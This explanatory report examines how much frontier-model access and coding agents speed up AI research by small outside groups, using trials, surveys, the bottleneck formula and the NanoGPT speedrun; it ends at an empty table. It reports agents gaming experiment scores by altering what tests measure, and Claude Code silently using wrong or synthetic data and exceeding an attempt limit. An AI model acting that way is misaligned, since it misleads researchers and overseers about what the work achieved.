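# Whether access to frontier models speeds up AI research by small outside groups

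## What AI research needs, and how outside groups get access to frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The few companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have thousands of staff or very large computing budgets. Many small outside groups also do AI research. They include university labs, start-ups, non-profits and informal teams, each with perhaps 1 to 50 people and far less computing power.

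Since 2025, frontier models have begun to do part of the research work themselves. The most important tool for this is the coding agent, a model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic released one, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Outside groups can pay to use the same agent, though not always with the same model. A team of five can now hand off work that used to require one more person, or perhaps fifteen more, but it is not obvious how much this speeds up its research.

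### The inputs to AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and collecting the data), running them, and analysing the results. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks at a frontier company and scores each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The scores are the authors' own judgement. Some of the tasks have no real counterpart in a small group. For example, a team with eight rented chips does not need anyone to keep a large cluster working through a training run.

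These stages use ideas and judgement, engineering labour, data, and experiment compute, which is the computing power spent on trying out ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also count as inputs the compute for the final training run and "inference compute", the computing power that runs the AI models helping with the research. A small group that rents a model is in effect buying inference compute.

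AI agents mostly add labour. Whether that helps a group short of compute depends on how well labour can substitute for compute, which economists have not settled even for the large labs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two opposite estimates. In its baseline model, labour and research compute are strong substitutes. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution near zero, so more labour without more compute may achieve very little. If that also holds for outside groups, agents should help a small group a good deal with questions it can settle on small models, but hardly at all with questions that require a frontier-scale run.

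CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers. More of them named talent than compute as a limit on their choice of projects, and they cited missing data more often than compute as a reason for rejecting a project. Academics differed little from people in industry. But one of the researchers explained to AIhub that academics without much compute have already picked subfields and projects that don't need it. The survey therefore measures how constrained people feel within the work they have chosen, not how constrained they would be if they tried to do what a large lab does. It also predates coding agents, so the talent shortage it found may have eased since.

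Large labs are short of resources too. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint is that it wants more chips, even though Nvidia makes them. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a new bottleneck as agents write more of it, and staff now produce far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. A large lab is therefore short of compute and of people with the time and judgement to decide which work should get it. A small group is short first of people to do the work, then of data and of compute for anything large, so it can test fewer ideas, though they may be as good as anyone's.

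### Four routes to a model

A group can get access to a capable model in four ways. Three are forms of hosted access, in which the model runs on machines owned by its developer or a cloud company. The fourth is to download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy, run and retrain.

| Route | What the user can change | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| App or coding-agent subscription | Instructions, and the files and tools the agent may use | Prompts, outputs and whatever files the agent reads, all linked to an account |
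| Programming interface (API) | Also the standing instructions, the settings and all the software around the model | Prompts, outputs and volume of use |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also the model's behaviour, through further training on the user's examples; the provider keeps the weights | The training examples, and later prompts and outputs |
| Downloaded open weights | Everything, including the parameters and any safeguards trained into them | Nothing after the download, if the group runs the model on its own machines |

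Providers may not keep everything they can see, and their retention rules have changed. By default, OpenAI logs API use to monitor for abuse and holds the logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic normally keeps no conversation content from its API, but in June 2026 its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a 30-day retention period for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Business customers objected, and within three months Anthropic announced a way to monitor for misuse without holding their prompts, as CX Today reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In December 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* still gave 30 days as the rule for these models, with an exception for eligible organisations, whose safety data goes into their own storage. A two-person team with an ordinary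 API account can expect the provider to store its prompts for a month.

Subscriptions also differ in whether the lab may train on what users send. Under Anthropic's *Data usage* terms, people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company may train new models on their sessions, including Claude Code sessions. The company does not train generative models on what commercial customers send to Claude Code. A small group on a cheap personal plan with the setting switched on therefore gives the large lab some of the data that both of them are short of.

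Hosted access also lets the provider decide which model answers. Anthropic built classifiers into Claude Fable 5 that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Nobody can impose this kind of fallback on a group that holds the weights.

How much the lack of fine-tuning hinders outsiders depends on what they use the model for. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, predicts that it will matter little to people who only want help with research, because the labs have already tuned their models for research-like tasks. A commenter replied that people who study AI systems need to train the model and look at its internals, which they can't do through a chat window or a standard API.

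### Uplift, and three things people measure

Uplift is how much more, or how much faster, a group achieves with a model than it would without one. Relative uplift is a small group's uplift divided by the uplift that a large lab gets over the same period. If agents make the small group 1.6 times as fast and the lab twice as fast, relative uplift is 0.8: the group has sped up and is still losing ground. (The distance in computing power between the two is a separate matter, and agents do nothing directly to close it.)

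Arguments about uplift go wrong mostly because people quote one measure as if it were another. Three are in common use.

Time saved on a task is the easiest measure to collect and gives the largest numbers. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, analyzed the coding-agent transcripts of seven of its own technical staff and estimated that the agent cut the time for the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. According to the analysis, this is a soft upper bound, and the true gain in productivity is probably substantially lower. People give an agent the jobs it is good at, including some they would otherwise never have done.

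A group cares about how many projects it finishes or, more loosely, the value of the work it does. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 129 of them academics and PhD students, and asked them to estimate gains in both speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median estimated gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

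The evidence on whether AI speeds up progress in model capability comes from inside the labs. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI, at a time when it had shared the model only with selected partners. The average answer was about 4 times. From this the company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than 2 times, because promising ideas still need testing at scale, which takes compute.

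Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, estimated how much research speeds up when researchers produce more code. Anthropic's staff were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers spend half their time coding, and code and other work combine in the way economists most often assume, researcher output rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of 8. Allowing for wordier and less useful code, Kwa puts the real figure at around 2.5. But research also needs compute. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, and compute is held fixed, even a 2.83-fold rise in researcher output makes research and development only 1.77 times as fast.

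The last conversion is the least certain. Anthropic thinks that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40 times, ten times what it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about 5.3 times. It also doubts that the observed gain is 4 times, and offers a low-confidence guess nearer 1.55. Part of the disagreement is over what the staff were estimating. Someone who does this week's tasks 4 times as fast as they could without AI is less useful than someone who does everything 4 times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

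### The bottleneck formula

Much of the gap between these measures is arithmetic. Suppose a project takes time T, and an agent speeds up a share f of that time by a factor s while the rest stays as it was. The new time is (1 − f)T + fT/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes half of a project's time (f = 0.5) and an agent makes coding 4 times as fast (s = 4), the project takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.6. An infinitely fast agent would give a speed-up of 2, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before. In general, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − f), which is close to 1 when f is small. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives the example of a stage that takes a fifth of the project's time. Making that stage 20 times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of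 only 1.235, against a maximum of 1.25.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 result about parallel processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to agents by treating the part of a task that is new, and so needs human thought, as the part that does not speed up. *Queue & AI* (2026) instead identifies checking as the slow step, now that generating code is quick. The formula assumes that the work that does not speed up stays fixed, but an agent can increase the amount of checking by producing more output.

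The formula may also be too pessimistic. It assumes that tasks are done one at a time, but a researcher can have an agent prepare the next experiment while the current one runs. It also holds the project fixed, whereas people change what they do when a tool makes some tasks faster. To account for this second point, METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks (those you would have done anyway), uplift in value, and uplift on new tasks (those you choose once you have AI), and shows that for someone who allocates their time well, the first is the smallest and the last is the largest. The formula gives uplift on old tasks, which is 1.6 in the example above. Suppose the researcher in that example keeps spending half the day on coding and so produces 4 times as much code. If value depends equally on code and on everything else, in the sense Kwa assumes, uplift in value is 2. Uplift on new tasks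 is 2.5, because the larger amount of work would have taken 2.5 times as long without AI.

Kwa gives evidence that people do adjust. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the other half were a rigid bottleneck, code output at Anthropic could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. Even if AI-written code is nearly twice as long as human-written code for the same task, the increase is well over that limit.

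The share of research time spent on coding, f, can matter as much for relative uplift as the quality of the model. If f = 0.5 for both a lab and an outside group, and the lab's internal agent makes coding 10 times as fast while the public one makes it 4 times as fast, the lab speeds up by a factor of 1.82 and the outsiders by 1.6. That lead is modest given how much better the lab's agent is. If both use the public agent but coding takes only 30% of the lab's time, the lab speeds up by 1.29 and the small group, still at 1.6, gains on it. These shares are invented, and good measurements of them for small groups would be useful.

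### The worry, and the hope on the other side

The argument for controlling outside access to frontier models depends on four claims. The first is that access meaningfully helps small groups do AI research. The second is that it changes what they can build, beyond letting them finish the same modest projects sooner. The third is that governments and the public find it harder to watch small groups than large labs. These three claims explain the worry about access. The fourth, that controls can limit the problem with tolerable downsides, is needed to justify acting on it.

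Each step has some support, though often from statements about other kinds of organizations. Anthropic expects firms with 100 staff to increasingly match the output of firms ten times their size, but this is a forecast about business in general. It also writes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, but there it is discussing how to verify a pause among well-resourced labs. Chan and colleagues, writing about large companies, warn that if research needs radically fewer people, a handful of them could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities with few internal or external checks. The same concern applies to a team that was small from the start, but such a team also has far less compute to do anything dangerous with, and if it uses hosted access, the provider sees every prompt.

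Much of the research that monitors the large labs comes from small outside groups such as evaluators, academics and safety non-profits. *Model access for third-parties* argues that giving these people the same models as lab insiders might do more good than making their organisations ten times larger. The concern is that outsiders will get the models late. On one set of forecasts quoted there, the best internal model in June 2028 speeds up software research 2.8 times, compared with 1.5 times for a model six months older. By February 2029 the figures are 84 and 3.3. These are projections from a model of AI progress, and the essay says they probably overstate the gap, since outsiders work on things AI helps with less. Still, controls that slow down careless start-ups can also slow down the people who would test their models, and researchers at outside safety groups were already complaining in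 the comments that the safeguards on Fable 5 got in the way of their work.

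## Coding agents: how much time they save outside researchers

A small group that wants to improve on a method from a recent paper first has to get the paper's code running and reproduce the baseline, the published result that a new method must beat. It then has to write the code for the new experiment, debug it and analyze the results. Coding agents can now write most of the code at each of these steps, but they save far more time on some than on others. Evidence on the total time saved is indirect, because the best trials so far have studied software developers and social scientists.

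### What an agent does in a research project

To reproduce a baseline, an agent reads the paper and its code, installs the libraries, runs everything and compares the output with the published tables. The output often doesn't match. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model do this for 4,452 published packages of code and data. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Somebody still has to work out whether the article, the package or the workflow is wrong, but hardly any research group could have paid people to check that many packages. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, did something similar in a field closer to AI research. They gave OpenAI's agent, Codex, a set of instructions for replicating papers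 and released twelve workspaces that it produced. They also gave it follow-up prompts, which they released.

Coding agents can save the most time in writing the experiment. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026) is unusual in reporting where the human effort went. It compares 26 methods for turning X-ray scanner data into images, and an agent wrote all of its code. The agent added 13 of the methods in two days, then ran about 1,100 iterations on roughly 134 hours of GPU time. This took only hours of hands-on human work, based on an estimate of 7.5 minutes per code change. The code that converted the scanner's spiral measurements into a usable form was much harder. It took many supervised rounds to get the physics right, and this accounted for most of the human work in the project.

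An agent has an advantage over a chatbot in debugging because it can run the code, read the error and try again. In *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?*, Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) cite a benchmark of econometric tasks on which this process raised the share of correct results from 79% to 97%. The same World Bank team gave agents the test it uses to hire research assistants, and the agents scored between 77% and 81%. However, their code was complex, and the reasons for their analytical choices were unclear. This matters in data analysis because two defensible choices can give different answers without either producing an error message.

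The worst failures are the ones the agent doesn't report. Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, describes Claude Code using the wrong dataset files, and using a synthetic dataset, without flagging either for checking, and the results looked plausible. In another case, the agent took its target from the wrong row of a paper's results table, and the mistake became apparent only later. The agent also made 38 attempts when the limit was 20, because it had not yet beaten the baseline.

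Users have to check an agent's work, which takes time. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists went back to ask for clarification, checking or revision, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise. A thousand lines of working code from an agent probably need more checking than a chatbot's reply. Using an agent may also leave people less able to check the code. In the user study in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), students with coding agents were more productive but understood less of the code. In a university lab that trains PhD students, this may cause problems a year or two later.

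### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known trial of AI coding tools is now mostly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR worked with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. They randomly assigned each of 246 tasks from the developers' own to-do lists to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers thought AI was speeding them up, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. That overestimate is now more relevant than the slowdown, because nearly every large productivity figure cited comes from people judging their own speed.

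METR (2026) then ran a second trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

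METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because the developers who gain most from AI had stopped taking part. More developers than in the first trial refused to do half their work without AI. The pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain some of the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could do in two hours but would take a person twenty. Some didn't finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. People who worked on something else while an agent ran could not easily say how long a task had taken.

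Most of this pushes the estimate down, so METR treats it as a likely lower bound. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much more. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, of "material acceleration". The intervals alone don't support that claim; the argument for it depends on which developers and tasks were missing from the sample.

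Anyone who tried to run this trial in a machine-learning lab today would face the same problem, because the researchers worth studying would refuse to give up their agents. One way around this is to recruit people who have never used an agent and give one to half of them.

### A trial with 400 social scientists

In March 2026, the organisers of the most informative trial so far recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. They gave 400 of them free access to Claude Code for two months, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the people with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

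Access changed how they worked, but only moderately:

| Share using AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks (rerunning an analysis under different assumptions) | 39% | 28% |

For each of these tasks, most people with free access still did not use AI. The 14% is therefore an average over many researchers whose habits hardly changed, and the effect on someone who uses an agent every day could be much larger. Only 31% paid for access once the free months ended, so many of the others may have had no agent for the last four of the six months.

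This trial comes closest to the situation of a small outside group. The participants worked outside the AI companies and ranged from third-year PhD students to full professors. The trial assigned access at random, and its outcomes included finished papers, which matter more than lines of code.

Random assignment turned out to be important. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) had surveyed 1,260 social scientists before the trial and compared the 20% who already used coding agents with others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Users were starting about 10% more projects and posting about 75% more working papers, but they weren't submitting more papers to journals. The trial found a similar gain in projects but none in working papers, perhaps because two months of access was too short for one to appear. But much of the 75% difference probably arose because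 productive people took up agents early. Comparisons of AI labs that use agents heavily with labs that use them less have the same weakness.

The trial has other limitations. Six months is a short time to produce a social-science paper, which may have to wait for data and then go through several drafts. People who had not tried a coding agent by March 2026 may also be those with the least use for one. The recruitment notice presented the trial as an MIT study with accounts donated by Anthropic, and Anthropic's economics team published the results. Because Anthropic sells the tool, it would benefit from finding an increase in papers, so its report of no increase is fairly credible, but the gain in projects it reported deserves a little more caution.

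The largest gap in this evidence is that none of it covers AI research. Agents should help more there, because much of the work is coding and an experiment can finish overnight. Usage data also suggest this. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the research conversations in Claude Code. However, AI researchers are more likely than, say, sociologists to have to wait for GPUs, which may limit how much time an agent saves them.

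### Evidence from closer to AI research

Suwannik's study is about computational research itself, and a small group could easily copy its method. Suwannik used a chatbot with web search to look for recent papers with public code and data, then had Claude Code try to reproduce each paper's baseline and beat it. The eleven papers came from fields that included image segmentation, graph machine learning and bioinformatics. Claude Code reported an improvement on all eleven, each within one working day. Some improvements were large, including a combinatorial optimisation algorithm that ran 193 times as fast as the published one and a bioinformatics tool that typically ran 10.5 times as fast.

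Suwannik's eleven improvements on eleven papers are less impressive given how the study was done. The search asked for papers whose code could run on at least two datasets within 30 seconds, which excludes most work that involves training a model of any size (Suwannik relaxed the limit for the machine-learning case). The agent chose which measure to improve and stopped as soon as it had beaten the paper on that one, sometimes at the expense of others. In the network security case, the original simulator was proprietary, so the agent built a substitute and compared its results on that with the paper's results on the original. Suwannik did not run any of the code outside Claude Code, audit it line by line, or check whether someone had already published the same improvements. The study also had no comparison with a person working without an agent, so it provides no estimate of time saved. It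 does show that a researcher can get eleven promising leads from about eleven days' work, though finding out which of them are real would take longer.

The 193 figure measures the speed-up of the algorithm, not of the researcher. For a group short of computing power, a faster algorithm may still be more valuable than faster work by the researcher. If an agent makes experiment code run ten times as fast, the group can run ten times as many experiments on the same machines. Schwartz and colleagues got at least one calculation to run more than ten times as fast, with similar or better accuracy, in 496 of their economics articles, or about one in nine. Such gains are probably rarer in model training, where most of the computing already happens inside heavily optimised libraries.

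The strongest claim from an academic AI researcher comes from Tim Dettmers, whose university lab builds software for running large models on ordinary hardware. Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, writes that work which used to take a year of engineering and experimentation now takes weeks, sometimes days. This is testimony without a list of dated projects to support it, and the post is partly an advertisement because it announces a release of the lab's own agent tools. Still, Dettmers runs the kind of group in question and says that the students there use these tools every day. Dettmers also argues that publishing a single paper has become easy and that the hard part is now building a set of tools that work together.

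Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned academic machine-learning researchers to use a coding agent, though a good one could test how much time the agents save. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (April 2026) noted the lack of controlled evaluations of agent-assisted research, so it relied on figures from programming and customer support.

The nearest substitute for data on outside researchers is METR's survey of technical workers, more than a third of whom were academics and PhD students. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may well be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 trial best, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people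 who claimed gains of 10 times or more on at least two questions. It could find public output for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### How a large saving on coding becomes a small gain in research

These results look contradictory. Dettmers describes a speed-up of ten times or more, while the social scientists produced no extra papers at all. The bottleneck formula accounts for much of the gap. Take an invented machine-learning project that lasts 30 weeks:

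| Step | Weeks without an agent | Weeks with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and choosing the question | 5 | 5 |
| Reproducing the baseline | 3 | 0.5 |
| Writing and debugging the experiment | 7 | 1.5 |
| Waiting for runs to finish | 5 | 5 |
| Analysing results | 3 | 1.5 |
| Checking the agent's work | 0 | 2 |
| Writing the paper and responding to reviewers | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 30 | 22.5 |

The agent makes the two coding steps five times as fast, cutting them from ten weeks to two, but the whole project becomes only 1.33 times as fast. Without the two weeks of checking, it would be 1.46 times as fast. If coding and analysis took no time and needed no checking, the project would still take 17 weeks, making it 1.76 times as fast.

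Most of the time saved comes in the first half of the project, and the last seven weeks don't get any shorter. A researcher who gets an agent can therefore start the next project sooner, and extra projects will show up in a survey six months later before any extra papers do. If the researcher has no more time for writing than before, some of those projects may never become papers.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. It used records from 718 software companies to compare those that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised the amount of code written by 30% but had no statistically significant effect on the number of tasks finished, and the estimates rule out a rise in finished tasks of more than 12%. Code review got slower, and reviewers sent more of the code back for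 changes. Part of the gap between code written and tasks finished is expected, because coding is only part of the work. If coding became 1.3 times as fast and made up 46% of the work, the formula would give a gain of about 12%, and a smaller share would give a smaller gain.

The gain is not always lost in review, at least not before code is merged into the codebase. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft and estimated that those who adopted agents merged about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. Savelieva warns, however, that merging a change is not the same as delivering value. A research team of three can skip formal review altogether, so it may turn more of its extra code into results, but more of those results will be wrong.

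The formula also suggests that a better model may add little once a group has a decent one. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it in Claude Code mostly switched to the older Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper, reports that the rate at which developers got work merged barely changed, and that adopting any coding agent had made far more difference than the choice of model. The interruption was short, though, and the merge rate may not capture a stronger model's advantages, such as solving hard problems that the weaker one can't.

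The formula can also test Dettmers's account if we work back from the reported speed-up. Cutting a year to four weeks is a 13-fold speed-up. Even with an infinitely fast agent, that is possible only if at least 92% of the original year went on work the agent can take over. This is believable for a lab that writes software to make models run faster, because its product is code and a benchmark shows within minutes whether a change has helped. In the invented project above, the share is 43%, so no agent could cut the 30 weeks to fewer than 17 unless it also shortened the runs or took over some of the reading and writing.

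## Automated experiments on a small budget

In the projects described so far, a person chose each experiment and judged the result. If a computer can score the result, a group can have an agent choose, run and judge experiments overnight. This appeals to a team of three, which has nobody to run experiments at night. The team's gain depends on how good the scoring is and how much of the easy work other people and agents have already done.

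### The loop

The best-known public example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It runs on a single GPU, the type of chip used to train models, and has three files that matter. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and nobody changes it. The second contains the model and the training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions in ordinary English, which the human edits. The loop then runs as follows:

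1. The agent reads the instructions and the training code and chooses a change, such as a different learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's parameters).
2. It edits the code and trains a small language model for five minutes.
3. The fixed code measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it goes back to the previous version.
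5. It starts again with another change.

Each run lasts five minutes, so the agent can do about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. The fixed run time also lets it fairly compare a large, slow model with a small, fast one. But the best design depends on the chip, so groups with different hardware can't compare their scores.

Karpathy left the loop running for about two days on nanochat, a small language-model project he had already tuned by hand. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent discarded about 97% of the changes it tried, which is practical only if each experiment takes minutes.

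So the loop needs a score that is fast, cheap and reliable. Some parts of AI research have one. For example, a group can time a piece of code in seconds, and some improvements to training show up in small models. But as METR points out, a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it can see the effect of a change to a frontier model's pretraining. Much research has no fixed score for the loop to improve.

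A university group has tried the loop on a messier problem, training a simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), Claude ran more than 70 experiments on a workstation with four GPUs. The humans set the broad direction, and the agent edited the code, started the runs and killed the ones that hung. It reduced the robot's error in following speed commands to 0.263, and got that result five times. Its most useful discovery was probably that boxes and stairs in the simulated terrain were making the simulator freeze. Until then, many runs never finished, so the agent had no score to improve. The study didn't compare the agent with a person doing the same work, so it doesn't show how much time the agent saved.

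### How the score can mislead

If you train the same model twice with different random seeds (which determine its starting parameters, among other things), the scores differ slightly. The best of 100 runs of unchanged code will beat the average by about 2.5 standard deviations, and an automated loop that keeps every change that raises the score will record this luck as progress. It may also miss real improvements from then on, because they have to beat a lucky score.

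Checking a result properly takes a lot of computing. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the start-up Prime Intellect in August 2026, tested 18 models as agents that had to get a small model's loss (its prediction error) below 3.28. Prime Intellect accepted a result only if the average of eight training runs beat that target by about 0.0014, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand tries. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for a single run, so the luckiest of 100 runs would look about 0.003 better than it should. Averaging eight runs removes most of the risk of mistaking luck for progress, but it takes eight times as much computing as a single run. Some agents screened ideas with less computing by comparing two versions of the code on the same random seed, which removes most of the noise.

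Even without measurement noise, an agent that tries hundreds of changes against one test set will gradually fit the model to that test set. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes a similar loop, recommends keeping a separate test set for the final report. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026) applies the method to software for simulating molecules. Its loop ignores improvements below a fixed threshold and also scores each version on molecules outside the training set.

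An agent can also raise the score by cheating. Agents tried this in early versions of METR's tests, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents couldn't edit, and checked that the model was untrained when the timer started. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, all three models tried to change what the test measured, Claude Fable 5 most persistently. Their measured gains of 22% to 23% include the effects of this, so the real gains were smaller. A small group that sets up such a loop has to build these protections itself and read through the changes the agent kept.

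### Whether the loop needs a frontier model

Much of what the agent does in autoresearch is tuning, which means choosing good values for settings such as the learning rate. Free software has done this for well over a decade. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared nine methods on Karpathy's task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and they ran each one three times. The starting score was about 0.991, and lower is better:

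| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Agent editing the code, Qwen3.5 27B (open-weight) | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES (classical tuning) | 0.9785 |
| Agent editing the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE (classical tuning) | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Qwen3.5 0.8B (open-weight) | 0.9766 |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the best classical methods beat agents. That conclusion is too strong for Opus 4.6, whose gap to TPE is about a tenth of the typical difference between repeat runs. Even a tie is a weak argument for paying for a frontier model, and the comparison leaves out the time the models took to respond. The weaker language models were bad at learning from failure. Two of the methods based on Qwen could see earlier crashes but still chose settings that exceeded the GPU's memory about half the time, about as often as random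 guessing did.

The hybrid is the most interesting method for a small group. CMA-ES runs the search, and in 30% of trials it passes what it has learned to a language model, which can override its next choice. Even with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, small enough to share a GPU with the experiments, the hybrid did as well as the best classical method. But classical tuning still required Ferreira and colleagues to set the range for each of 14 settings by hand, and a tuner can't fix a bug or add a component that isn't on its list.

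### Two years of the NanoGPT speedrun

To know whether agents' improvements are worth much, we need to test them on a problem that people have already worked hard on. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. According to METR's April 2026 study of the contest's history, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

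Most of the speed-up came from fairly ordinary ideas. METR's researcher classified each record with Claude Code's help and found that shallow and moderate contributions accounted for about 21 of the 31-fold speed-up. Early contestants mostly used known techniques from papers and software libraries, but about a third of the later records relied on new ideas.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. All four agents were specialised systems built by teams working on automated research, and METR rated none of their contributions as deep. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had spotted. Four records are too few to show that agents' contributions are shallower than people's, since most recent human records weren't deep either. We also don't know how many failed attempts preceded these four records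 or how much the records cost to produce.

The speedrun is also some of the best evidence on what outsiders can do without much computing power. METR interviewed two contestants who set 25 records between them. Each used about $3,000 to $4,000 of GPU time in total, and one worked mostly on a free Google Colab chip. METR quotes one of the two, without saying which, as saying that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". You would expect this in a contest that anyone with one GPU can prepare for, and it may not be true of research on larger models.

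### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to compare how much agents and human researchers achieve for the same money. Let A(x) be the percentage improvement from spending x dollars on an agent and its experiments, and H(x) the improvement from spending x dollars on human researchers. The agent achieves more on small budgets, but people achieve more once spending passes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which A(x) = H(x).

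METR first had to estimate H. The two contestants recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or 14.5 hours for each 1%. METR then used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, METR got about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. These figures are rough. They leave out the work behind any published paper that a contestant borrowed from, and one contestant had spent about 500 further hours thinking and chatting about ideas over the year.

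METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, at 85.56 seconds. Each had access to 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The improvements from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300.

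A horizon of $3,000 represents a small improvement. People improve the time by 1% for every $2,500 spent, so an agent that matches them at $3,000 has improved it by 3,000 / 2,500 = 1.2%, or about one second on a run of about 86 seconds. METR estimates that all the human work on the speedrun up to April 2026 would have cost about $250,000.

The horizon also depends heavily on the estimate of human costs:

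| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
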